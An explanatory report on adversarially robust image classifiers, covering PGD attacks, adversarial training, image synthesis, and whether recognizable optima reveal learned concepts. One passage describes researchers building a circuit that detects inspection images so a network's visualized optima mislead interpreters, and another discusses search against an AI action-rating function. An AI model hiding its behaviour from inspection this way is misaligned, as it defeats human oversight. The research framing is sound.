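# What the recognizable optima of adversarially robust image classifiers show about the concepts they have learned

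## How is an input optimized against a robust classifier?

An adversarially robust image classifier is a neural network trained to keep its answer when someone alters an image slightly. If one starts from a blurry patch of colour and adjusts its pixels step by step to raise the network's score for "dog", the patch often ends up looking like a dog. With an ordinary classifier, the same procedure usually produces what looks like noise to people. Researchers have taken the recognizable images as a sign that robust networks learn concepts closer to human ones than ordinary networks do. How well the images support that reading depends on how the procedure makes them, particularly on how far it moves from the training images.

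### Scores, adversarial examples and budgets

An image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. A picture 224 pixels on a side is a list of 150,528 numbers. From this list the network computes one number for each class, the score. In its raw form a score is a logit, $z_c$. The network then converts the logits into probabilities,

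$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the logarithm of the probability can serve as the score too. The two are not quite interchangeable, since a search can raise the log-probability of "dog" either by raising the dog logit or by lowering the logits of its rivals. Training adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which for an image $x$ with label $y$ is $-\log p(y \mid x)$. A low loss for a label is therefore the same thing as a high log-probability for it.

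Papers on this subject often use three data sets. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and the networks discussed below take them as inputs of 224 by 224 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each. Restricted ImageNet merges some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, so that 118 dog classes become a single "dog" class.

An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Adversarial examples for spam filters go back to 2004, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025). In 2013, two groups independently found an effective way to make them for neural networks by following gradients. Ordinary networks have almost no resistance to these attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tested a standard ResNet-50,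 a widely used network design, on ImageNet. It classified 76.13% of test photographs correctly, but only 0.13% after an attack changed each one by an amount that is hard to see.

To say how large a change is, one needs a norm. For a change $\delta$ with one entry per input value, the two usual norms are

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

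The L2 norm is straight-line distance, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest norm that an attack may use. With an L2 budget of 3, an attacker can turn three pixels from black to white, because this changes nine values by 1 each and the square root of 9 is 3. The attacker could instead change all 150,528 values of a large image by about 2/255 each, where 1/255 is one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The L-infinity norm is 1 for the first change and about 0.008 for the second. Neither norm models human perception well (Zhao 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*), but each makes explicit how much an attacker can change an image.

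### Training on the worst small change

Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning process. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y).$$

The inner part attacks the current network by searching for the change within the budget that maximizes the loss $L$ on a training image $x$ with correct label $y$. The outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the average loss on the attacked images. In practice the two alternate. For each batch, the training program attacks the current network, then updates the weights using the attacked images and their original labels. This assumes that no change within the budget alters the correct label, which is safe for small budgets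 but false for large ones, where a change can turn a dog into something else.

Adversarial training produces a model that is robust in the sense that its answers mostly hold within the stated budget around natural images, but not necessarily under larger changes. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. It was still 89.3% accurate under their strongest attack at that budget, but accuracy fell sharply just past 0.3. Some fall is unavoidable, because an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same flat grey.

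Robust training gives only partial protection, even against attacks within the training budget. Engstrom and colleagues trained a robust ImageNet network with an L2 budget of 3. It classified 57.90% of unaltered test photographs correctly, and 35.16% under attack at that budget. A standard network classified only 0.13% correctly under the same attack, but it was 18 percentage points more accurate on unaltered photographs.

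### Projected gradient descent

No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, because the loss has many separate peaks. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows with an L2 budget.

1. Start from the image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gives, for each input value, how fast the loss changes when that value changes. The network's weights stay fixed.
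3. Rescale the gradient to length 1 and move the image a fixed distance $\alpha$, the step size, along it.
4. If the image now lies further than $\varepsilon$ from where the budget is centred, shrink the total change until its length is exactly $\varepsilon$. Then cut off any value below 0 or above 1, so that the result is still an image.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

In symbols, with $g_t$ for the gradient at step $t$ and $\Pi$ for the correction in step 4,

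$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha\, \frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_2}\right).$$

For a very small change, the loss rises by approximately the sum of the products $g_i \delta_i$. Among all changes with a given L2 length, the one that points along the gradient makes this sum largest. Under an L-infinity limit, the sum is largest when every value moves by the full amount allowed, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, so the L-infinity version of PGD uses only the signs. The method is called "descent" even though it climbs the loss, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.

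PGD finds a high point, but not necessarily the highest. Mądry and colleagues took individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each. The searches ended at many different places, but their final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better, though they granted that isolated higher peaks could exist. In this report, an "optimum" therefore means the input that a search returns, which may not be the highest-scoring image. The same network may also give many other images a high score, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) studies the whole set of high-scoring images.

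### From attack to image synthesis

PGD can generate images with two small changes to the attack used in training. The training attack raises the loss on the correct label. To generate an image, PGD instead lowers the loss on another chosen label, which raises that label's score, and uses a budget large enough for the image to change visibly.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues attacked robust networks with much larger perturbation budgets than those used in training. In the L2 norm, the budget was 40 instead of 1 on restricted ImageNet and 4.7 instead of 0.314 on CIFAR-10. The altered images took on features of another class, and people could often mistake them for members of that class. The same attack on standard networks produced noisy versions of the original images.

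A year later, largely the same group at MIT turned the observation into a method. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used one robust ResNet-50 per data set, with default settings and no second network to judge or correct the pictures. They trained each network against seven-step PGD attacks in the L2 norm. They used the customary attack budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and scaled it up roughly with the square root of the number of input values. Restricted ImageNet images have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 images, so their budget was seven times larger, at 3.5. The budget for full ImageNet was 3. They did not tune these budgets, and they report that a CIFAR-10 network trained with a budget of 1 gave almost the same results.

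Synthesis begins with a seed. Raising a class score by PGD is deterministic, so the same starting image would give the same result every time, and variety has to come from the start. For each class $y$ the group computed the mean $\mu_y$ and covariance $\Sigma_y$ of that class's own images and drew the seed at random from the Gaussian distribution with those parameters:

$$x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_y, \Sigma_y).$$

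Such a distribution records only the class's average colour at each position and how pairs of values vary together. For the large images, the group shrank the photographs by a factor of four before fitting the Gaussian, then enlarged each draw by repeating pixels, so an ImageNet seed is a mosaic of flat squares, each four pixels on a side.

From the seed, the search looks for

$$x = \underset{\|x' - x_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min} \; L(x', y),$$

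which means the image within distance $\varepsilon$ of the seed to which the network gives the highest log-probability for class $y$. It runs for 60 steps of PGD, and whenever the image strays outside the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the seed, the projection brings it back. The step size is 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on the two ImageNet sets, with budgets of 30 and 40. Nothing in the objective asks for realism. Earlier attempts to picture a class with an ordinary network had needed an added term or a separate model to keep the image natural-looking.

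The resulting images were varied and many were easy to name, and the group showed random samples rather than the best ones. On two automatic quality measures, the images did well on the Inception Score but not on the Fréchet Inception Distance. With small additions to the objective, the same procedure filled in missing parts of photographs, sharpened low-resolution images and turned rough sketches of animals into textured pictures. It also turned horses into zebras, but the conversion went wrong with a network trained with the L-infinity norm, which appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky.

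The seed can account for layout and colour in some pictures. If most photographs of a class have sky at the top and grass at the bottom, the seed will have blue at the top and green at the bottom before the search begins. But the seed cannot explain the results of a further experiment, in which the group started from photographs of one restricted ImageNet class and raised the score of another. After 500 steps with a budget of 300, the images again resembled the target class.

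The robust ImageNet network behind the synthesized pictures was only 45% accurate. In a footnote, Santurkar and colleagues find it interesting that such a weak classifier had a representation rich enough to produce features of 1,000 classes. The accuracy was low even for a robust network, since Engstrom and colleagues list the same training settings and report 57.90%. It is easy to read too much into this figure, because with 1,000 classes many errors are near misses, such as mistaking one breed of terrier for another. Still, a network can produce a good picture of a class even if it misclassifies more than half of ordinary photographs.

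Based on these results, Santurkar and colleagues wrote that robust models have more human-aligned gradients and suggested that robustness may offer a path to "a more human-aligned machine learning toolkit". They did not claim that the networks' boundary between dogs and other things matches people's. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that the best current robust models remain markedly misaligned with people in how they categorize. The method is still used. For example, *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) trains a classifier against PGD attacks so that its gradients can guide generated images toward a chosen class.

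### How far the search travels

An L2 budget is easier to picture as a change per input value. Dividing the budget by the square root of the number of values gives the size of each change if the search uses the whole budget and spreads it evenly, or the root-mean-square change if the spread is uneven. For an image with 150,528 values, the divisor is about 388, so a budget of 3 comes to 0.0077 per value, or about 2/255, and a budget of 40 comes to 0.103, or about 26/255. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the divisor is about 55.4.

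| Search | Training budget | Search budget | Ratio | Average change per value, training | Average change per value, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, from Gaussian seeds | 3 | 40 | 13 | 2/255 | 26/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet, from Gaussian seeds | 3.5 | 40 | 11 | 2/255 | 26/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet, from photographs | 3.5 | 300 | 86 | 2/255 | 197/255 |
| CIFAR-10, from Gaussian seeds | 0.5 | 30 | 60 | 2/255 | 138/255 |

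The training budgets may overstate how far the attacks in training reached. For restricted ImageNet, the appendix of the synthesis paper lists a step size of 0.1, so a seven-step attack can move at most 0.7 from its starting point, a fifth of the budget. The step size could be a misprint, since Engstrom and colleagues list 0.5 for a nearly identical network.

A change of 26/255 everywhere would be visible but mild. The search can also concentrate its budget in one region. A budget of 40 can shift every value by a quarter of the full range over a square patch about 92 pixels on a side, which is a sixth of the picture and large enough for a dog's head. With a budget of 3, the same shift can cover only a patch about 7 pixels on a side.

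On CIFAR-10, a budget of 30 hardly limits the search. If two images have independent values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the squared difference between corresponding values averages 1/6. The squared distance over all 3,072 values therefore averages 512, which puts the images about 22.6 apart, within the budget. Every possible CIFAR-10-sized image is within the budget of a mid-grey image, because no value can move by more than 0.5 and the furthest images are 27.7 away.

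The step count matters more than the limit on distance from the seed. In the code for the group's software library, which the guide *Input manipulation with pre-trained models* reproduces, no step is longer than the step size. On CIFAR-10, 60 steps of 0.5 can move the image at most 30 from its seed, so the projection back into the ball never changes it. On ImageNet, 60 steps of 1 could move the image 60 from its seed, so the limit of 40 does constrain it. That limit is also well below the distance between two random images of that size, which is about 158. The limit of 300 in the experiment with photographs again rules out almost nothing.

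These budgets are upper limits, and a search may stop before reaching them. Even a short search can end outside the region that training covered, which consists of small balls around the training images, with a radius of 3 for the ImageNet network. The Gaussian seeds already lie outside this region. A seed is made of flat squares of 16 identical pixels, whereas a photograph with any ordinary texture varies inside nearly all such squares, and an average discrepancy of 2/255 is enough to put the two more than 3 apart. The finished optimum would fall inside the region only if the search reproduced some training photograph almost value for value.

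Developers cannot close the gap by training with a budget of 40, because changes that large can alter what an image shows, as Tsipras and colleagues note about their own large budgets. Training would then penalize the network for giving the right answer.

Robust training does have effects beyond its budget. Engstrom and colleagues altered one photograph until the activations in the network's next-to-last layer matched those of a different photograph. A small alteration was enough for a standard network, but a robust one allowed no close match until the permitted distance was far larger than the training budget. They concluded that training with a small $\varepsilon$ changes a network's behaviour globally. The sharp fall in accuracy just past 0.3 on MNIST shows that this effect need not carry over to every network or every kind of attack. Both results describe how particular networks behave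 beyond the budget. The training objective, as Zhao describes it, requires stable predictions only around typical data, and the optima lie far outside the region where training enforced that stability.

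## What would a recognizable optimum have to show about the learned concept?

The usual argument that a dog-like optimum shows a learned concept starts from how the image was made. The search changed the image only to raise the network's dog score, and nothing in its objective described a dog. The resemblance must therefore have come from the network, and a network that can supply it must have learned what a dog is.

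Most of this argument holds up, since the seed alone cannot explain the features people recognize. The last step is weak because a network's learned concept of "dog" is the set of all inputs it assigns to the class, and an optimum is only one member of that set. The set can contain many dogs and also many inputs that are not dogs.

### Four claims

A recognizable optimum might count as evidence for any of four claims, listed here roughly in order of strength:

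1. One search from one seed returned a recognizable image.
2. Most searches do, for a given search method and a given way of drawing seeds.
3. Every input that scores high for the class and lies within a stated distance of a natural image is recognizable.
4. Every input that scores high for the class is recognizable, wherever it lies.

The claims about one search and about most searches describe what a procedure returns, so synthesis experiments can test them directly. The random samples from Santurkar and colleagues make the claim about most searches plausible for their networks and seeds. The samples' Inception Score on ImageNet was 259, above the 233 of BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, but this adds little evidence. The score is higher when predictions are confident, and Santurkar and colleagues attribute their result to the samples being essentially adversarial examples,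 which tend to make other networks confident too.

The claims about every input also cover inputs that no search has visited, so no number of good samples can establish them. Adversarial training aims at a version of the claim limited to inputs near natural images. If a network were perfectly accurate and perfectly robust within its budget, it would give any input within that budget of a natural image the image's correct label. So small a change would leave the image's content visible, so every such input that scored as a dog would look like one. Real networks fall well short of this. The robust ImageNet network, for example, is 35% accurate under attack. Even a perfect network would have this property only within a distance of 3 from natural images, while the search for an ImageNet optimum may move a distance of 40.

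Whether that matters depends on the use. A program that sorts holiday photographs may never meet a strange high-scoring input. But if something is searching for high scores, it could find any high-scoring input within its reach, so the concept is correct only if the claims about every input hold. Goodfellow (2018) prefers a definition of adversarial examples that fits this stricter requirement. He defines them as inputs that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not they are small changes to natural inputs. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an essay on adversarial examples and AI alignment, applies the same reasoning to a function that rates an AI system's possible actions. The function may be right on nearly all natural inputs and still be unsafe as the target of an enormous search.

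### A robust model with the wrong concept

A model with two input values can distinguish the claims. Each input is a pair $(a, b)$, with both values between 0 and 1. The true concept is $a \ge 0.5$, so $b$ is irrelevant. The training data contain only $(1, 0)$, which belongs to the class, and $(0, 0)$, which does not. The model has learned the score $\max(a, b)$ and assigns an input to the class if the score is at least 0.5.

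This model classifies all its data correctly and is robust to every L-infinity change below 0.5. Such a change to $(1, 0)$ leaves $a$ above 0.5, and one to $(0, 0)$ leaves both values below 0.5, so neither answer changes.

Gradient ascent on the score raises whichever value is larger and leaves the other unchanged. It takes the seed $(0.2, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, which is in the class and is the counterpart of a recognizable image. It takes the seed $(0, 0.2)$ to $(0, 1)$, which has the same score but is not in the class. The table compares the model with one that has learned the correct score, $a$.

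| Input | In the true class? | Score $\max(a, b)$ | Score $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), in the training data | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0), in the training data | No | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | No | 1 | 0 |

Seeds spread evenly over the square lead to a true member of the class five times out of eight, and seeds close to $(1, 0)$ always do. An experimenter who draws seeds from a distribution fitted to the class's own data, as in the synthesis method, could therefore see only successes. The claim about inputs near natural ones also holds for any distance below 0.5, but the claim about all inputs is false.

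A larger training budget would not fix the model, because the norm limits changes to $a$ and $b$ equally, whereas the concept allows any change to $b$. With a budget of 0.5, an attack can move both training inputs to $(0.5, 0)$, which would then need two opposite labels. A training example at $(0, 1)$, labeled "not in the class", would expose the error.

Optima are even less useful for detecting the opposite error, where the learned concept leaves out genuine members, because searching for high scores cannot reveal what was left out. The score $\min(a, 1-b)$ fits the same data and is just as robust. Its only maximum is $(1, 0)$, and every input it places in the class belongs there, so all four claims are true. Yet it assigns a score of 0 to $(1, 1)$, which is a genuine member.

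These examples prove that a robust classifier can have learned a wrong concept, but they don't show that training tends to produce one. MNIST offers a partial parallel in real networks. Its pixels are almost all pure black or pure white, so the data are widely spaced, as in the two-value model. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) rounded every pixel to black or white before a plain network classified the image. The smallest L-infinity change that fooled this network had a median size of 0.34, the same as for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, compared with 0.08 for a plain network without rounding. At a budget of 0.3, the adversarially trained network was still more accurate, with 88% against 64% for the network with rounding. Rounding uses no knowledge of what digits look like, so a network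 can gain a good deal of robustness on MNIST without such knowledge. When Schott and colleagues started from random noise and altered it to raise a digit's score, the adversarially trained network gave unrecognizable images a probability above 90% of being that digit.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved a more general result in *Don't trust your eyes*. For neural networks in general, knowing a function's highest and lowest values and the inputs that produce them gives no useful guarantee about its other values. Any network's function has a counterpart with the same extremes but such different values elsewhere that no rule can reliably tell from the extremes whether a new input scores nearer the maximum or the minimum. For example, if $a$ and $b$ range from 0 to 1, a search could return $(1, 0)$ as the highest point and $(0, 0)$ as the lowest for both $a$ and $\max(a, b)$, yet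 at $(0, 1)$ the first score is at its minimum and the second is at its maximum.

A guarantee becomes possible if the function is known to change slowly everywhere. Suppose the score $f$ never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance. An input at distance $d$ from the optimum then scores at least $f_{\max} - Ld$, which is in the upper half of the range whenever

$$d < \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2L}.$$

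For $\max(a, b)$, with distance in the L-infinity norm, $L$ is 1 and the formula covers inputs within 0.5 of $(1, 0)$, which is exactly the region where the model was already robust. Adversarial training discourages rapid change near the training data but is not known to limit it elsewhere, so the theorem guarantees little about distant inputs. It doesn't rule out that the optima of actual trained networks are informative most of the time.

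### How much one picture should change a belief

Evidence that falls short of proof can still shift the odds. Let $C$ be the hypothesis that the network's concept is right, $M$ the hypothesis that the network is merely robust, and $R$ the observation of a recognizable optimum. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(C \mid R)}{P(M \mid R)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(M)} \times \frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(R \mid M)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a network with the right concept gives a recognizable optimum with probability 0.95, allowing for some failed searches, and a merely robust one does so with probability 0.6, close to the five in eight of the two-value model. The ratio is then about 1.6, and a recognizable optimum raises the probability that the concept is right from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.6), or about 61%. The figures are only illustrative, and the two hypotheses simplify what is a matter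 of degree.

The same arithmetic may explain why the pictures are so persuasive. If an ordinary network gives a recognizable optimum only 5% of the time, seeing one favours "merely robust" over "ordinary" by 12 to 1. A recognizable optimum is thus strong evidence that something changed in training, but weak evidence about how far the change went. An unrecognizable optimum with a high score is more informative about the concept. It has a probability of 0.05 if the network has learned the concept and 0.4 if the network is merely robust, so seeing one would lower the probability that the network has learned the concept from 50% to 11%.

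A search is informative to the extent that a wrong concept would make it fail. Ten independent successes would raise the probability that the concept is right from 50% to 99%, but ten searches of one network by one method are far from independent, so they provide less evidence than that. In the two-value model, searches seeded near $(1, 0)$ succeed whether the score is $a$ or $\max(a, b)$, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a thousand successes would add no evidence.

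Someone who controls the network can also make the optimum worthless as evidence. Geirhos and colleagues added a small circuit to a standard ImageNet network, including a detector that told natural images apart from images generated in the search for an optimum with 99.5% accuracy. With this circuit, a class unit could respond to feathers in photographs while its optimum showed a doughnut. They could also make the optima show the Mona Lisa, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Nobody expects ordinary training to produce such a circuit. But they also found that, throughout the first two thirds of an unmodified network's layers, the activations for a class's optimum differed from those for photographs of that class about as much as the activations for photographs of other classes did. That network had no adversarial training, so the result may not carry over to robust ones.

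### The case that robustness selects the right features

The favourable reading is strongest when it begins with the training objective rather than the images. Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a way to impose a prior, a built-in preference for some features over others. People ignore very small changes to an image. Training a network to ignore them too gives it more of the invariances of human vision, and so encourages it to use features that people use. We should then expect its optima to be recognizable, and the noise from ordinary networks also fits this account.

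Their experiments went well beyond synthesizing one class at a time. Starting from photographs or noise, they raised single components of the representation, the next-to-last layer's activations, from which the network computes each logit as a weighted sum. They added no term to favour natural-looking images, and their L2 limit of 1,000 had no effect because two images of this size can be at most 388 apart. A given component produced the same kind of feature, such as stripes or red limbs, from different starting points. The test photographs that activated the component most strongly also contained that feature, which is some reassurance that the search had not found a pathway irrelevant to natural images.

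They also reconstructed images from their representations by starting from noise and searching, with effectively no limit on distance, for an image whose activations matched the target's. The result resembled the target even when the target belonged to a class absent from training or was a structured random pattern. Results like these should raise the likelihood ratio more than additional images of dogs generated from dog-coloured seeds would, because a network that was only locally robust would be less likely to produce them.

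*Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the recovery experiment. With the plain search and a robust ImageNet ResNet-50, people judged the result closer to the target than to the noise seed 99.5% of the time. In a harder comparison, people matched results to the right one of three similar photographs 97% of the time. The researchers then added a term to the search that rewarded visual difference from the target, while still keeping the activations close. They measured visual difference with LPIPS, a network-based metric tuned on people's similarity judgements. By that metric, the share of results closer to the target than to the seed fell from 51% to 14%. For a robust CIFAR-10 network, it fell from 63% to 0.3%.

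This matters for class scores because the logits depend only on the representation, so an image with the same activations as a dog photograph gets the same dog score, whatever it looks like. If the second search really found images that look nothing like their targets, the claim about all high-scoring inputs is false for these networks, even though the plain search almost always succeeds. The 0.6 in the earlier calculation would then be too low, and the likelihood ratio for a plain search would be close to 1.

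The size of the drop is uncertain, however. LPIPS was used both to guide the second search and to score its results, so the search may partly have exploited flaws in LPIPS, which is itself a network. People judged only the results of the plain search, and LPIPS rated those as closer to the target in only 54% of cases, far less often than people did. The paper's example images support its conclusion, but having people judge the second search's results would have given better evidence.

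One result from the same surveys is a problem for the favourable reading and does not depend on LPIPS. A ResNet-18 and a VGG16, trained on CIFAR-10 with the same budget, had similar accuracy under attack (51% and 48%). But people matched the plain search's result to the target 96% of the time for the ResNet-18 and only 39% for the VGG16. Something besides measured robustness must therefore help make the results recognizable.

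### The case for a wider test

Critics of the favourable reading argue that robustness to small changes is too narrow a property to support it. They argue that networks rely on superficial regularities in their data and fail when those regularities change, and that adversarial examples are a special case of this familiar weakness. Gilmer and colleagues (2019) support part of this account in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, with evidence and theory that adversarial errors and errors on randomly corrupted images are two forms of the same phenomenon. They recommend testing defences on noisy images as well.

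Training against one family of changes may then remove the regularities that those changes disrupt and leave others in place. Adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to changes in medium and fine detail, but it can make them more sensitive to coarse changes. In one comparison, it reduced accuracy on images with simulated fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. People can still name most foggy photographs, so these errors are omissions from the learned concept, like the score of 0 for $(1, 1)$, and even a perfect set of optima would not reveal them.

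*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, a recent paper, argues the contrary view more broadly. It reports that even the most robust networks confidently assign far more images to each class than people would. Its searches from uniform noise gave recognizable images for only a few classes of the most robust networks, so even the claim that most searches give recognizable images depends on the starting images.

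*Ironing Out the Squiggles* is more hopeful. It discusses a 2018 disagreement between the AI alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected learned functions to keep odd errors, or "squiggles", that a powerful search could find. Christiano thought adversarial training would probably remove them, given a large enough network and enough data. The essay leans towards Christiano's view, mainly because of experiments by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo in which images altered to change a robust network's answer also changed people's answers. The alterations had an L2 size of up to 30, while typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart. This evidence bears more directly on the claim about inputs near natural images than synthesis from seeds does, but it covers only the changes that one kind of search found.

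The essay's other example, the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, shows why that matters. PGD turned a 9 into a 4 or a 7 by deleting part of the loop, as a person might. Schott and colleagues attacked the same group's network with a method that uses only the network's decisions, not its gradients. The median L2 change needed to fool it was 1.4, where the original paper had reported more than 5, and the smaller changes made little sense to people. PGD had found the sensible-looking changes but missed errors much closer to the original images.

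A reader commenting on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* objects that adversarial training only patches symptoms. The reader adds that training on inputs far from any example requires correct labels, which can no longer be inferred from a nearby labelled image. In the two-value model, someone would have to label $(0, 1)$ as outside the class. For images, people would have to label a vast number of strange inputs, which is slow and costly, and their judgements may contain errors that a search can exploit.

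## Why do the optima look right?

Each step of a search for an optimum follows the gradient of the class score, so if the final image looks like a dog, the gradients must on balance have pointed towards dogs. Researchers call gradients perceptually aligned when following them changes an image in ways people see as adding features of the target class. Robust training might produce such gradients, in which case a recognizable optimum would be a sign of robustness. But the design of the network or the search might also produce them in a network with little or no robustness.

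### Noise along the data and noise off it

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) explain the effect of robustness geometrically. They assume that natural images lie on a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values. Turning a dog's head or dimming the light moves an image along this surface, while adding static moves the image off it.

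Near an image $x$, the surface is almost flat, and the flat space touching it at $x$ is the tangent space. A small random change $u$ splits into a part within the tangent space, the on-manifold noise $u_{\text{on}}$, and a part at right angles to it, the off-manifold noise $u_{\text{off}}$. The gradient $g$ of a class score $f$ splits in the same way. Two fractions then describe the score at $x$. The first is the share of the gradient that points off the surface, and the second is the share of the score's response to noise that off-manifold noise alone can produce.

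$$\rho_{\text{gradient}} = \frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}, \qquad \rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2}$$

The equivalence theorem states that, for Gaussian noise, the two fractions become equal as the noise shrinks to zero. The proof starts from the fact that a tiny change $u$ alters the score by about $g \cdot u$, the sum of the products $g_i u_i$. If each entry of $u$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $(g \cdot u)^2$ is $\sigma^2\|g\|^2$, and for the off-manifold part it is $\sigma^2\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$. Dividing the second average by the first cancels $\sigma^2$ and leaves the fraction for the gradient.

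So if a score hardly reacts to off-manifold noise, its gradient lies almost entirely along the surface, and a small step along that gradient changes the image much as natural variation would. A gradient that pointed in a random direction would lie mostly off the surface, and that part of it would look like static. For CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues work with a surface of 128 dimensions in a space of 3,072, so only about 4% of a random gradient's squared length would lie along the surface.

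### What the best possible classifier would do

A gradient that stays on the surface could still change the wrong things, such as the background. Srinivas and colleagues therefore consider the Bayes-optimal classifier, which calculates class probabilities from the true distribution of images in each class. If the classes are equally common, its gradient for class $y$ is

$$\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid y) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(x \mid j).$$

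Each term on the right is a direction in which images of some class become more common. Such directions lie along the surface, and so does any weighted sum of them. (Off the surface every class has probability zero and the formula breaks down, so they replace the true distribution with a slightly noisy one.)

The subtraction also removes whatever the classes have in common. Srinivas and colleagues call the parts of an image that carry information about the class the signal, and the rest the distractor. If cats and dogs appear in front of the same variety of backgrounds, the background is the distractor. If it contributes the same vector $d$ to every class's term, its contribution to the whole gradient is $d - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, d$, which is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. The gradient then changes only the signal. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesize that gradients look right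 to people exactly when this is true.

Their definition requires only that the distractor, seen alone, carries no information about the class, which is not enough for the cancellation. Suppose a classifier must tell black cats from grey ones, and the background shows how bright the light is. The light is the same for both classes on average, but knowing it helps the classifier judge the fur's shade. If the fur pixel is $s + n$, with $s$ the true shade and $n$ the lighting, and the background pixel is $n$, the best classifier subtracts the background pixel from the fur pixel. Following its gradient then changes the background as much as the fur. The theorem holds if signal and distractor are also independent of each other within each class, which is at best roughly true of photographs.

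Srinivas and colleagues also point out that when a data set has many diverse classes, backgrounds themselves carry information about the class, so there may be no distractor left. Following even the best classifier's gradient would then add scenery along with the animal.

### Why robust training might have the same effect

Adversarial training makes no reference to any surface, and an L2 budget allows the same amount of change in every direction. Srinivas and colleagues argue that training nevertheless treats the directions differently, because robustness costs accuracy in some of them and not in others. They use a simpler method than adversarial training to make the point, a penalty on the size of the gradient. Since the two parts of the gradient are at right angles, the penalty splits:

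$$L + \lambda\|g\|^2 = L + \lambda\|g_{\text{on}}\|^2 + \lambda\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2.$$

All the training images lie on the surface, so the network can only tell them apart if its scores change along the surface. Shrinking the on-manifold part of the gradient therefore eventually raises the loss $L$, while shrinking the off-manifold part does not affect it. A moderate penalty should mostly remove the off-manifold part, and accuracy should drop only once the network also becomes insensitive to changes along the surface.

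In a linear model, one can follow this exactly. Its score is $w \cdot x$, so its gradient is the weight vector $w$, whatever the image. Suppose each input has two values and the second is 0 throughout the training data. With squared error as the loss, every training update adds a multiple of some training input to $w$, so the second weight never changes from its random initial value. This does no harm on the data, but it leaves an arbitrary component in the gradient. A penalty on $\|w\|^2$ shrinks that weight to zero. In general, the penalty leads to weights that are a weighted sum of the training inputs,

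$$w = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i,$$

and any change at right angles to all the training inputs then leaves the score exactly as it was, however large the change.

Real networks are not linear, and natural images lie on a curved surface. Srinivas and colleagues say they have experimental evidence, but no rigorous proof, that robust training makes networks robust to off-manifold noise in particular.

### Three regimes of robustness

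They trained small ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including gradient penalties, noisy training images and adversarial training, each at a range of strengths. They estimated the tangent space at each image with an auto-encoder, a network that compresses the image to 128 numbers and then reconstructs it. They then added on-manifold and off-manifold noise of the same size and measured how much each classifier's output changed.

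Ordinary networks reacted more strongly to the off-manifold noise than to the on-manifold noise. As robustness got more weight in training, the off-manifold reaction fell steadily, while the on-manifold reaction stayed about the same. Past a certain point, the on-manifold reaction began to fall too, and accuracy dropped steeply with it, as the cost argument predicts.

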